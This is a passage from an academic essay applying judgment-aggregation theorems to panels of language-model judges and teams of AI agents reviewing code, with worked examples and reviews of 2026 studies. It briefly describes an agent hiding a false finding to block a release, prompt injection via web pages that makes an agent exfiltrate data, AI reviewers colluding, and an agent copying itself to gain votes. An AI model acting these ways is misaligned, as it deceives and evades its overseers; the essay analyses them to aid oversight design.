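The control desideratum requires that members have the final say on part of a group's agenda, but De Haan does not discuss such members. A decisive member may look like the neuroscientist, because the group must adopt that member's judgment whatever everyone else thinks. De Haan could answer that the power isn't arbitrary if the members accepted the procedure that grants it. This answer is only partial, because John would be no more responsive to reasons if he had agreed to the implant.

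It matters more whether the group can take the power back. If a captain makes the final decision on when to sail but the board can withdraw this authority, the company gives up control of tonight's departure but keeps control of its policy. In *We the People*, which asks whether a state's voters are part of the agent that wages its wars, Collins and Lawford-Smith distinguish wide control over which options to consider from narrow control over the choice among them. The company can decide which options its captains have and let them choose. De Haan treats negative control as a matter of degree, so on this view even a permanent right over a few questions need not deprive the company of its duties.

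On the programming account, though, a member's sphere reduces the group's control. The group controls an act because another member would step in if the first failed. If only the chief officer can settle whether the doors are shut, nobody can step in when he gets it wrong.

Two spheres can also leave the company without a coherent position. Suppose the chief officer settles whether the doors are shut and the captain settles whether the ship should sail, while everyone accepts that it should sail only if the doors are shut:

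| | Doors shut? | Should sail? | Sail only if shut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief officer | no | no | yes |
| Captain | yes | yes | yes |
| Company | no | yes | yes |

Dietrich and List's 2008 theorem predicts this contradiction, because the two officers' questions depend on each other. The company can remove the contradiction by requiring the captain to wait until the chief officer reports that the doors are shut. The captain can still keep the ship in port, but can no longer insist on sailing. This limit on the captain's authority gives the company more control over whether its ships sail safely.

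The two kinds of control coexist more easily when a member's sphere has little to do with what the group is responsible for. If an employee chooses her own pension plan, the company does not control that choice, but it is also not to blame if she chooses badly.

Where they do conflict, the company has no claim to control for its own sake, if List is right about corporate rights. He argues that companies have no experiences of their own, so they can have rights only when this serves beings who matter in themselves, such as people and perhaps some animals. John can complain on his own behalf that the neuroscientist controls him, but if a captain's authority prevents the ferry company from keeping its doors shut, it is the passengers and crew who can complain.

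## A panel of language models whose votes are pooled

The groups discussed so far consist of people, but software developers now also form groups from language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in words. In the simplest arrangement, several models answer the same question without communicating, and an ordinary program counts their answers and returns the most common one. In a more elaborate arrangement, called multi-agent debate, the models read one another's answers and may revise their own before the system selects a final answer.

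Many panels grade the work of other models. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judge an answer against a list of assertions, and the majority decides whether it passes each one. The three models often disagree. Their agreement ranges from 0.58 to 0.77 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, and much of the disagreement arises because some models are consistently stricter than others. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, takes the median of three models' scores. If one of the judges comes from the same company as the model under test, the program averages the other two judges' scores.

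### When the 2002 theorem applies

List and Pettit's 2002 theorem poses no problem for a panel that answers one isolated yes-or-no question, because an odd number of models always produces a majority and there is no other answer for it to contradict. The theorem also poses no problem for a checklist whose items are independent of one another, like the family's questions about needing and affording a car.

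Questions with four possible answers are less straightforward. Suppose exactly one option is right, and three models choose A, B and C. If the panel took a separate majority vote on each option, it would reject all four. Panels avoid this by returning the option with the most votes and breaking ties by a fixed rule. Whether A wins then depends on how the other votes divide, so this method violates independence, but that is a minor drawback compared with getting no answer.

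The theorem matters when a panel returns several connected verdicts, such as the items on a grading rubric and an overall grade that depends on them. Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2026), in *STRIVE*, use a rubric of this kind for sets of four sentences intended for psychology experiments. The sentences describe the same event with different people in it (a goalie, a referee, a hockey player and a ballerina each catch a soccer ball) and should range from clearly plausible to clearly implausible. A set fails unless all four sentences have the intended degree of plausibility. Baghel and colleagues apply one model's verdicts at a time, so they have nothing to pool. But three models could grade a set by the same rule as follows:

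| | Sentence 1 right? | Sentence 2 right? | Sentence 3 right? | Sentence 4 right? | All four right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model B | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Model C | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Every model fails the set, but each rejects a different sentence, just as Pettit's workers rejected the pay sacrifice for different reasons. A deployer who looks only at the overall grade would miss the contradiction. In a system like the one Baghel and colleagues built, the model that writes the sentences uses the evaluator's verdicts to decide which ones to revise. The panel would fail the set without marking any sentence as faulty, so that model would have no verdict showing which sentence to correct.

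### The missing experiment

Searches of preprints found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measures how often a panel's pooled verdicts contradict one another, though one could have been published elsewhere. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* gives "AI-powered e-democracy" as a reason to study the question, but its results are theoretical.

Researchers have found that a single system's answers can contradict each other. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), forecasting systems based on language models usually receive each question separately and commonly violate elementary rules of probability. For example, a system might give a bill a 30 per cent chance of passing this year and a 20 per cent chance of passing within two years. The paper proposes grouping related questions, obtaining a forecast and its reasoning for each, and then reconciling the forecasts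 together. In the paper's tests, this improved both consistency and accuracy.

These findings complicate any future experiment on panels. Pooled verdicts may conflict simply because the models contradict themselves, and, as with List and Pettit's court of poor logicians, an experimenter could not tell from the vote totals whether this had happened. The experimenter would have to record every model's complete set of verdicts, set aside the inconsistent sets, and check whether pooling the rest still produces contradictions.

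*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) comes closest, though it studies a different failure. Its panels of three models classify evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it, or conflicting. Under one set of instructions, all three models called the claim supported or refuted in roughly two thirds of the cases where the evidence conflicted. Under another set, almost half of the panel's errors on these cases arose because one model reported the conflict and the other two outvoted it. Majority voting can therefore discard a correct minority verdict even when the panel's answers are consistent. When a single report of conflict was enough to stop the panel from calling a claim supported or refuted, the panel recognised 89 per cent of the conflicting cases, but its accuracy on claims with clear evidence was 67 per cent, against 78 per cent for the comparison method.

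### Nine models, about two independent votes

Deployers form panels mainly in the hope that the other models will outvote any one model's mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this hope if the voters are competent and err independently. The theorem is the yes-or-no version of Dietrich and List's result that the median becomes more accurate as a group grows.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether models err independently. Nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, each judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted the most common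 human label as correct.

Kohli then calculated how far each pair of models tended to be wrong on the same items. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. On MNLI, the average across the 36 pairs was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this figure into an effective number of independent votes. For *k* models with an average correlation of *r*, the number is

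*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 therefore provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes. Adding more models would barely help, because at this correlation the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single model | Predicted accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
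| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

Even a unanimous vote was weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those answers, about one in eleven, were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, only about one in 5,000 unanimous answers would be expected to be wrong.

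Choosing models from different companies lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for two models from the same company to 0.39 for two from different companies. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. In six of nine cases, removing one model improved the panel's accuracy.

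Parts of the design may exaggerate the problem. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so when the models agree on a reasonable minority reading, their agreement counts as a shared error. But even on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models provided only 2.67 effective votes. Models can also fail together because some items are harder than others. Kohli's predictions allow for this by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, but this adjustment accounts for only 7 per cent of the shortfall on MNLI. It is also imperfect, since an item that people find easy may be hard for a language model.

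Kohli estimates that ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same items. The estimate uses labels drawn at random for each item rather than labels from a fixed group of ten people, who might share habits, so it gives only a rough idea of how much more independent people are than the models.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a weaker correlation but reached a similar conclusion. The average correlation among its ten models was 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies. In up to 28 per cent of comparisons between two systems, the difference was statistically significant only if the judges were treated as independent, without allowing for their shared errors.

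### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models without internet access 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Law students and a legal team wrote the questions, and experts checked them. All 15 models were right on the same 95 questions and wrong on the same five. On the other 205, some were right and others wrong.

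The panel's most common answer was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, so Manrique and colleagues conclude that the panel "knows" the answer but that no way of combining the votes without an answer key can recover it. They attribute this to shared misconceptions, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If that average includes questions only one model missed, it overstates the agreement, because a single wrong answer counts as full agreement.

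The figure of 98.4 per cent doesn't show that the panel contains knowledge that is lost in the vote, because if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on about 98.7 per cent of questions. Some of the shared failures come from the questions themselves. Two of the ten hardest were about a resolution that the models had not received, another depended on a recent ruling that they had probably never seen, and one contained a contradictory figure.

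The vote still did almost ten points better than the 15 models' average of 74.6 per cent, and it beat 11 of them. A deployer who doesn't know which model is best would therefore gain by pooling them, but one who has a few hundred questions with known answers can find the best model and use it alone, with a fifteenth of the queries. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that the median of three models was less accurate than the best comparable judge on every set of tasks it tested, by up to 14.7 percentage points.

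Copies of a single model make an even less useful panel. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 13 freely available models in teams of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3 per cent of the time on average, and at least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4 per cent of the problems, but voting gained almost nothing over a single copy. All the copies draw their answers from the same distribution, so as the team grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. This removes occasional errors when that answer is right, but also removes occasional correct answers when it is wrong.

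*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows, for one model that judged the same grading criteria nine times, that pooling votes raises accuracy where the model is usually right and lowers it where the model is usually wrong. The model was usually right on about 80 per cent of the criteria, and on those a majority of seven votes was right 99.6 per cent of the time. On the rest, a single vote was right 10.5 per cent of the time and a majority of seven 2.4 per cent. The contrast is somewhat inflated, because the same nine votes were used to sort the criteria into these two groups.

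Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies read one another's answers and try again. In teams of five, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 34.1 to 61.9 per cent over three rounds. But the improvement was almost the same with one other copy as with 29, so it probably came mostly from the chance to think again after a first round that had asked for an answer before any reasoning.

Teams of different models did not beat their strongest member on questions with a definite answer, but a mixed team of five small models did beat its members at rough numerical estimates. Errors in an estimate can cancel out because one model may guess too high where another guesses too low, but averaging can't turn wrong multiple-choice answers into the right one.

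### Fewer contradictions, fewer corrections

Panels of similar models are less likely to produce the contradictions that the 2002 theorem describes. If all the members of a panel accept the same consistent judgment set, the majority accepts it too. But the panel is then no more accurate than any one member.

Agreement among the models can reduce both the panel's contradictions and the benefit of voting. Suppose three models judge whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant breached it, and whether both are true. Both are true, and each model has an 80 per cent chance of being right on each of the first two questions. If all their judgments are independent, the majority has an 89.6 per cent chance of being right on the contract, 9.6 percentage points better than a single model, and the panel contradicts itself in 9.8 per cent of cases. Now suppose that in half of all cases the three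 models give identical answers to all three questions. The contradiction rate falls by half, to 4.9 per cent, and so does the benefit of voting on the contract, to 4.8 percentage points. If the models always agreed, both would be zero.

A panel's verdicts may be consistent because its members are accurate or because they share the same mistakes. Dietrich and List proved that contradictions become rare when a large group of competent, independent members converges on the truth. But a deployer can't conclude from consistency alone that the panel works well, and can rule out shared mistakes only by testing it on questions with known answers.

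A deployer who finds more independent models will also have to be more careful about how, and in what order, the panel combines its verdicts. In the example with independent models, a premise-based procedure would be right about the combined question 80 per cent of the time, while a direct vote on it would be right only 70 per cent of the time. The whole difference comes from cases in which the panel would otherwise contradict itself.

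### Arrow's theorem and questions with correct answers

Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, draws a much more general conclusion from Arrow's theorem, that "an optimal decision-making process does not exist". Most of the systems he reviews decide by majority vote, by consensus, or by letting one model act as judge. To apply the theorem, he proposes to view each model's solution as its preference and the system's answer as the collective choice.

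One reason the inference fails is that the models don't supply the rankings the theorem requires. A model that answers "B" has not ranked A, C and D, and the system needs only one answer from the panel.

Arrow's conditions would be the wrong standard even if a deployer asked the models for rankings. Tillmann defines problem-solving, for most of the work he reviews, as giving an answer that researchers compare with a known correct one. On that definition, the best procedure is the one that is right most often, and one must exist for any given panel and type of question. Fifteen models choosing among four options can produce only about a billion combinations of answers. For each combination, some option is at least as likely to be right as any other. A procedure that always returns that option will be right at least as often, on average, as any other procedure.

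The best procedure may well violate Arrow's conditions. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question independently, and either answer is equally likely beforehand. One model is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 60 per cent. A majority vote is right 79 per cent of the time. Always following the first model is right 90 per cent of the time, and no procedure does better, because the first model has an 80 per cent chance of being right even when the other two both disagree with it. This procedure makes the first model a dictator in Arrow's sense. That would be a serious objection in a worker-owned company, but a deployer who wants correct answers has no reason to give each model an equal say.

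The deployer may not know how reliable each model is. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) treats this as a problem of weighing testimony. It assumes that every question has a hidden true answer, estimates each model's reliability from how the models' answers agree, without an answer key, and weights its votes accordingly. This works less well if the models share mistakes, since agreement on a wrong answer then makes them look reliable. When Kohli tried a related method on MNLI, accuracy fell from 72.0 to 70.7 per cent. Across all the datasets, the established methods that gave stable results closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between majority voting and the accuracy predicted for independent models, even when they could use correct answers to set the weights. These problems of estimation and correlated evidence do not depend on Arrow's theorem.

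Tillmann is right that no single procedure suits every system. For instance, majority voting is best for three independent models of equal accuracy but poor for the three just described. He also says that one can compare procedures by their benchmark results, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that none can be optimal.

Arrow's theorem becomes relevant when a panel has to rank several options and there is no correct ranking. Suppose a city asks three models to rank three budgets that trade road safety against cost and noise, and each model weighs these differently. The majority's preferences may then form a cycle, and the city can't resolve it by checking which model is right. It has to decide how much each consideration should count.

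## A team of AI agents with specialist powers

The models on a panel all answer the same questions, and a program counts their votes. A deployer can instead divide a task among AI agents, which use tools and take actions as well as answering questions, and let each agent make the final decisions in its speciality. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, recommend such specialised teams for safety. They regard a single model with broad abilities as a central point of failure, and think people can more easily check several agents with narrow abilities and permissions. In their example of an office assistant, no single agent should have access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication at once. Otherwise an attacker could hide instructions on a web page that make the agent send the data out.

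Separate permissions limit the damage one agent can do. But if two agents each have the final word on connected questions, the control theorem applies to them as it does to the climate panel.

### Two agents review a program

In this invented example, a company uses AI agents to write its software and orders a program that deletes customers' records 30 days after they close their accounts. A security agent decides whether the finished code is safe, and a specification agent decides whether it is correct, meaning that it does what the company ordered. The system releases code if and only if it is safe and correct. The company also wants the system to accept any judgment that both agents share.

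The security agent finds the code safe but judges that it deletes records a day too early. The specification agent counts the 30 days differently and finds the timing right, but objects that the program writes the deleted customers' names to a log file. The security agent has examined the log and found it well protected.

| | Safe? | Correct? | Safe and correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security agent | yes | no | no |
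| Specification agent | no | yes | no |
| System | yes | yes | no |

Each agent is consistent, but the system contradicts itself. It accepts "safe" from the security agent, "correct" from the specification agent, and "not both" because the two agents agree on it. This happens in only one of the two agents' 16 possible profiles.

The deployer could easily overlook the contradiction. If the program that controls releases reads only each specialist's verdict on its own item, it finds two approvals and releases the code, even though both agents would have called the code unfit for release if asked.

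Releasing the code may still be right, because each agent presumably knows its own field best. Suppose 80 per cent of the company's new programs are safe and 80 per cent are correct, independently of each other. Each agent is right 90 per cent of the time in its own field and 70 per cent of the time in the other's, and all their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 programs, the agents disagree as in the table about 53 times. About 47 of those programs are safe and correct, and the other six have a flaw. Releasing such programs is therefore better than holding them back unless a flawed release does more than about seven and a half times as much harm as holding back a good one. Deleting records that nobody can restore may well do more harm than that.

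On the same assumptions, the deployer could expect these results from four possible rules:

| Rule | Program in the example | Releases per 1,000 programs | Flawed releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each specialist decides its own item | released | 548 | 29 |
| Security agent decides everything | held back | 459 | 56 |
| Specialists decide, but a shared objection stops the release | held back | 495 | 23 |
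| Any objection by either agent stops the release | held back | 260 | 6 |

Real agents may do worse under every rule that relies on both of them. If they share mistakes, as the models on the panel did, they will more often both miss the same flaw, and neither will object.

### Giving one party the final word

The theorem requires two decisive members, so the deployer can avoid the contradiction by having only one. If the security agent decides everything, the system concludes that the code is safe but not correct, and does not release it. But the system then ignores the specification agent on the one question the deployer set that agent up to answer. Over 1,000 programs, this rule releases fewer good programs and almost twice as many flawed ones compared with letting each specialist decide its own item.

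A human approver would be a better choice. In the example, the approver could read both agents' reports and ask the company how it counts the 30 days. But someone who has to approve every program will slow down the releases, and may in time start approving programs without reading them.

The approver's power also has to replace the agents' powers. Suppose the security agent keeps the final word on whether the code is safe, and the approver gets the final word on whether it is both safe and correct. If the agent judges the code unsafe and the approver judges it safe and correct, the system contradicts itself, even without a unanimous judgment. An approver who can only veto releases avoids this problem, because they can hold back code without denying that it is safe and correct, just as the ferry's captain could stay in port after the chief officer reported the doors shut.

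The deployer might prefer to give the final word to another AI agent, an orchestrator that assigns the work and assembles the results. Hyland and colleagues warn that an orchestrator with unrestricted abilities and access would bring back the single all-powerful model that the team was meant to replace. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow mandates, having several of them check one another, and passing critical decisions to humans. Using several reduces the dependence on any one of them, but if two have the final word on connected questions, the original problem recurs among the orchestrators.

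### Agents that defer or stay silent

The contradiction also disappears if one agent defers to the other, by Dietrich and List's Theorem 3. If the specification agent adopts the security agent's verdict on safety, it must accept that the code is both safe and correct. The two agents then no longer both object to releasing the code, and the system can release it without contradicting itself. However, the specification agent's worry about the customers' names may disappear from the record. If both agents defer, they approve the code unanimously, although each had found a fault in it.

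Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, give some evidence of how much information agents can lose when they adjust to one another. They broke ethical and news issues down into separate facts, marked those critical to understanding each issue, and distributed them among language-model agents. They then counted how many critical facts survived successive rounds of discussion, which erased 72 per cent of them in the worst case. Wan and colleagues write that "agents can agree more while knowing less". They did not study code review, where a fault may be easier to state and harder to forget than a consideration in an ethical debate. A deployer can also reduce the loss by asking the specification agent to defer on the verdict but still report what it saw in the log.

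Under Theorem 4, it is enough for one agent to be silent outside its field. If the specification agent judges only whether the code is correct, it must also have no view on whether the code is safe and correct, because accepting "correct" and rejecting "safe and correct" would in effect mean calling the code unsafe. The system again releases the code, and nobody mentions the names in the log.

An agent that stays silent about safety needs no access to the security tests. Silence also suits the narrow, clearly defined roles that Hyland and colleagues recommend. Both silence and deference stop the system from contradicting itself, but neither makes the releases any safer in this case. The system still releases 548 programs out of 1,000, 29 of them flawed, exactly as it did when each specialist decided its own item and nobody looked at the joint verdict.

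### Separating the tasks

Theorem 5 suggests giving the agents tasks whose verdicts don't constrain each other. In the example, safety and correctness are independent, and they are connected only by the question of whether the code is both safe and correct. So the deployer could attach a separate consequence to each verdict. The security agent might decide which of the company's computers may run the program, while the specification agent decides whether to mark the order as complete. In this case, the security agent would let the program run, the specification agent would close the order, and the system would not issue a joint verdict that could be wrong.

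If the company then has to decide whether to run the program on real customer records, this option only postpones the difficulty, because that decision depends on both verdicts. It works better when the parts of a project have separate uses, as when one agent reviews a payment system and another reviews a newsletter's layout.

Safety and correctness may also be connected. If the company's order says that the program must be secure, code that isn't safe can't be correct. The agents then contradict each other if the security agent finds the code unsafe and the specification agent finds it correct, whatever they think about releasing it. To keep the tasks separate, the deployer has to take every security requirement out of the specification agent's instructions, but then nobody checks whether the company got the particular kind of security it asked for.

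### Letting a shared objection stop the release

The deployer may instead decide that the system must never release code that both agents consider unfit. In the example, the system holds the program back. To be consistent, it must then either overrule a specialist by rejecting "safe" or "correct", or leave at least one of these findings undecided. The rule gives no reason to prefer one finding to the other.

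If the system leaves both questions open, the agent that wrote the code learns that the code failed but not what to repair. The system could pass on the two objections, about the timing and the log, but in each case the responsible specialist thinks the objection is mistaken. The writing agent might waste effort on faults that don't exist, or introduce a real one while trying to fix them.

Across 1,000 programs, the rule prevents six flawed releases and holds back 47 good programs. The strictest rule in the table, under which any objection stops a release, reduces flawed releases to six but holds back 386 of the 640 safe and correct programs.

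When both agents say that something is wrong, it may be better to call in a human approver. The approver would then examine 53 programs out of 1,000, compared with 548 if a human had to confirm every release. If the approver always judged correctly, the system would release 541 programs, of which 23 would be flawed. This gives up the theorem's requirement that a specialist's verdict always prevail on its own item, but only in these cases. For a program that deletes records permanently, this seems the most sensible of the deployer's options.

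### Changing the agents or changing the rule

Deployers can get agents to defer or keep silent by rewriting their instructions, retraining them or choosing different models, all of which change the agents themselves. They can also change the rule that combines the agents' verdicts, by adding a human approver or letting a shared objection stop a release.

Rules are easier to check than deference. A programmer can run a rule on all 16 profiles and confirm that it never gives a contradictory result. Nobody can test an agent on every program it might review, so an agent that deferred in a thousand tests may still fail to defer on an unusual piece of code. The workers' company had the same problem when it relied on its members to be unidimensionally aligned. A deployer who relies on deference therefore needs a rule for the cases in which the agents don't defer.

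A new rule may also change what the agents report. Suppose training has rewarded the security agent for preventing faulty releases. In the example, it considers the code safe but incorrect. If each specialist decides its own item, the agent can stop the release only by calling the code unsafe, much as a member of the tenure committee stopped an appointment by voting against good teaching. The system would then hold back the code but record a false finding. If a shared objection is enough to stop the release, the agent can report honestly and still stop it, at least when the specification agent objects too.

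Some evidence suggests that both methods matter. *POIROT*, a 2026 paper on using agents to find out which of them caused a failure, reviews earlier experiments and reports that the choice between voting and consensus substantially affects accuracy, and that language-model agents that work together tend to conform. But deployers can learn little from published work about which complete system to choose. Tillmann found that papers rarely compare one multi-agent system with another, and that most compare theirs only with a single model.

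### When several agents count as one

The company's customers may not care how the two agents reach a decision and may just want to know what the system will do. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test for when one can treat several agents as a single agent. They are mainly concerned that simple AI systems might inadvertently form an agent with goals and abilities that none of those systems has alone.

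One test, based only on behaviour, counts a group as a collective agent if one can successfully predict what it does by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of a goal. To apply the test, one first builds a detailed causal model of the group, showing which decisions and events affect which others, what each agent is trying to maximise, and how each agent's policy would change if the surroundings or the other agents' policies changed. One then builds a simpler model with a single agent in place of several. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if interventions in the detailed model have the same effects, once translated, as the corresponding interventions in the simpler one. Finally, one checks whether the single agent responds rationally to some goal.

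The last step needs a safeguard, because anything counts as rational if every outcome satisfies its goal equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy changes in some circumstances.

The main example is an actor-critic system, a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards. One part, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the other, the actor, chooses the action with the highest prediction. The critic tries only to predict accurately and the actor tries only to get a high prediction, so neither tries to maximise the reward itself.

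Suppose one action earns a reward 20 per cent of the time and another earns it 70 per cent of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 and 0.7, and the actor takes the second action. If the surroundings change so that the first action earns the reward 90 per cent of the time, the critic raises its prediction and the actor switches. A single agent that wanted the reward would behave the same way. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any such probabilities in a simple version of the system. Their result solves a puzzle from earlier work, which had suggested that neither part has an incentive to influence its surroundings, although the whole system seems to have one.

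Two agents can share a goal without forming a single agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 1 point if both choose 0, 2 points if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. But two agents who each choose the best response to the other can get stuck at 0, because neither gains by switching alone. They count as a collective agent only if they reason differently, for example if each assumes when choosing that the other will adapt.

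Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that can rule out collective agency. If none of the policies behind a group's decision would change in response to changes elsewhere, the group isn't a non-trivial agent in any simple model that can represent every intervention and preserves the information on which the group acts. So two reviewing agents with permanently fixed policies would not form a non-trivial agent in such a model. The result would not apply if the deployer regularly retrained them to suit new conditions.

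Their last example compares voting rules. In a simulation, 1,000 citizens of five countries vote on how much their own country should pollute, and a tax or a campaign reduces how much individual citizens gain from pollution. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a model that treats each country as one agent, then tested how well it predicted the effects of 500 new interventions. Their baseline was the prediction that nothing would change.

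| Voting rule | Average error of the model | Average error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The result for the first rule follows partly from the model's design, because the country maximises the sum of its citizens' preferences, and this sum has the same mathematical form as the country's goal in the model. Jørgensen and colleagues call this rule unrealistic and present the whole simulation as a proof of concept. The result for the median is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that a median vote would look like the choice of a single agent.

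The random dictator's failure shows a difference from judgment aggregation. A group that adopts one randomly chosen member's judgment set is consistent each time, but an observer can't predict its next decision from any single goal. The release system makes contradictory judgments, but it always releases code that both specialists approve in their own fields, so an observer might predict its behaviour very well by treating it as one agent that wants to release safe and correct code. The contradictions don't affect this prediction and matter only when somebody asks the system to justify a release.

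Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their method to detect collusion, though they have not yet tested it on language-model agents. In some safety proposals, two AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge which is right. This works only if the debaters are opponents rather than parts of a single agent with some other aim. Likewise, the company gets two checks on its code only if its reviewers do not act as one agent that aims to release code quickly.

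### AI group agents in the literature

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of group agency on a much larger scale. They use "AGI" for an AI system roughly as capable as a typical human across most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large organisations of human experts. One route from AGI to ASI, they argue, would be for many AGI agents to form group agents such as fully automated corporations. They cite *Group agency* for the idea that such a group could have beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members.

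On this account, a group gains its abilities by breaking a problem into parts and giving each part to a specialist. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether such groups would have a central authority or coordinate through markets. They point out that central control may be easier for AI systems than for people, because an AI chief executive could communicate directly with every employee and would need fewer layers of management. They list how to steer such groups effectively as an important research question.

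Their discussion of group agents adopts List and Pettit's claim that groups can be agents, but not the limits List and Pettit place on it. They expect the agents to form "coherent" groups by specialising, but the release system is incoherent because its specialists each have the final word on connected questions. An automated corporation could still be coherent if its management could overrule its specialists, or if it sometimes acted against the judgment of every agent in it. Anyone who wants to steer such a corporation would need to know which of these it does.

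None of these works applies the control theorem to AI systems. Jørgensen and colleagues cite List and Pettit for their definition of a group agent. *DiscernBench* (2026), a test of how language-model agents behave in institutional settings, lists the 2002 theorem in its references. Other researchers may have applied the control theorem to AI agents, and its conditions do not exclude such agents.

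### Who answers for a bad release?

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) treats group agents as a special kind of AI system. In his view, an agent's hardware can be biological (a person or an animal), electronic (a robot) or social (a company). Companies and AI systems are both nonhuman agents, so they raise similar questions about responsibility.

Suppose the company releases the program, which does delete records a day too early, and some customers permanently lose data they had a day left to retrieve. Both agents can show that they considered the code unfit for release. If neither is the kind of agent that can bear responsibility, and the people at the company took reasonable care, there may be a responsibility gap, in which nobody is fully responsible for an act for which a human would have been responsible.

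As with companies, List holds people responsible for an AI system's actions only if they knowingly operated, authorised or designed it. He compares a designer with a parent, who helped to shape an adult child but is not normally responsible for what the child does. The comparison doesn't help the deployer much in this case, because the deployer wrote the rule that took no account of the agents' shared objection, and the harm came more from that rule than from anything unforeseeable in either agent.

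To prevent such gaps, List would extend his licence requirement for companies in high-stakes businesses to autonomous AI systems, or at least to their legal representatives. Where this is unrealistic, owners or operators could be strictly liable, paying for any harm even if nobody was at fault. He also discusses the "ethical black box" proposed by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, a device that continuously records a system's internal state, like an aircraft's flight recorder. For the release system, the recorder would have to store each agent's complete judgment set. If it stored only the two specialist verdicts, investigators would see two approvals but not the objection.

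Giving the system itself legal status would not remove the deployer's responsibility. A 2017 report of the European Parliament recommended exploring whether the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Critics replied that manufacturers wanted to escape liability. List answers that directors remain responsible for their own roles even though a company is a legal person, and that the same would hold for the people behind an AI system. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency for a similar reason, since an entity's actions can have legal consequences even if it is not a moral agent. According to Fourie, the legal agency of non-human collectives such as corporations is conventional, but their moral agency is contested.

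List acknowledges that no impossibility theorem supports his claim that an AI system's responsibility can't be reduced to the responsibility of humans. He thinks he needs such a theorem only for companies, because the members' attitudes make up the company's, whereas designers cause an AI system to have its attitudes. A team of AI agents involves both relations. The reviewing agents' judgments make up the system's, so the theorems apply to the relation between the agents and the system. They don't apply to the relation between the system and the company's engineers, who only cause it to have its judgments.

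### Where the comparison with human groups fails

List and Pettit introduced the control desideratum to protect a group's members from the group. In a team of AI agents, the deployer usually needs control most but isn't a member. The deployer can rewrite the rule, replace an agent or switch the system off without winning a vote. The control theorem therefore limits how much control the deployer can hand over to different agents while still respecting whatever they all agree on, but not how much the deployer can keep. The customers whose records the program deletes are neither members nor deployers, and the formal theory doesn't represent them.

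The theory also assumes a fixed list of members, but software can copy itself. Hyland and colleagues mention the danger of Sybil attacks, in which one participant poses as many. If an agent could start ten copies of itself, it would have eleven votes under majority rule. It would gain nothing under a rule that requires everybody to object, because the other agents would still have to object too.

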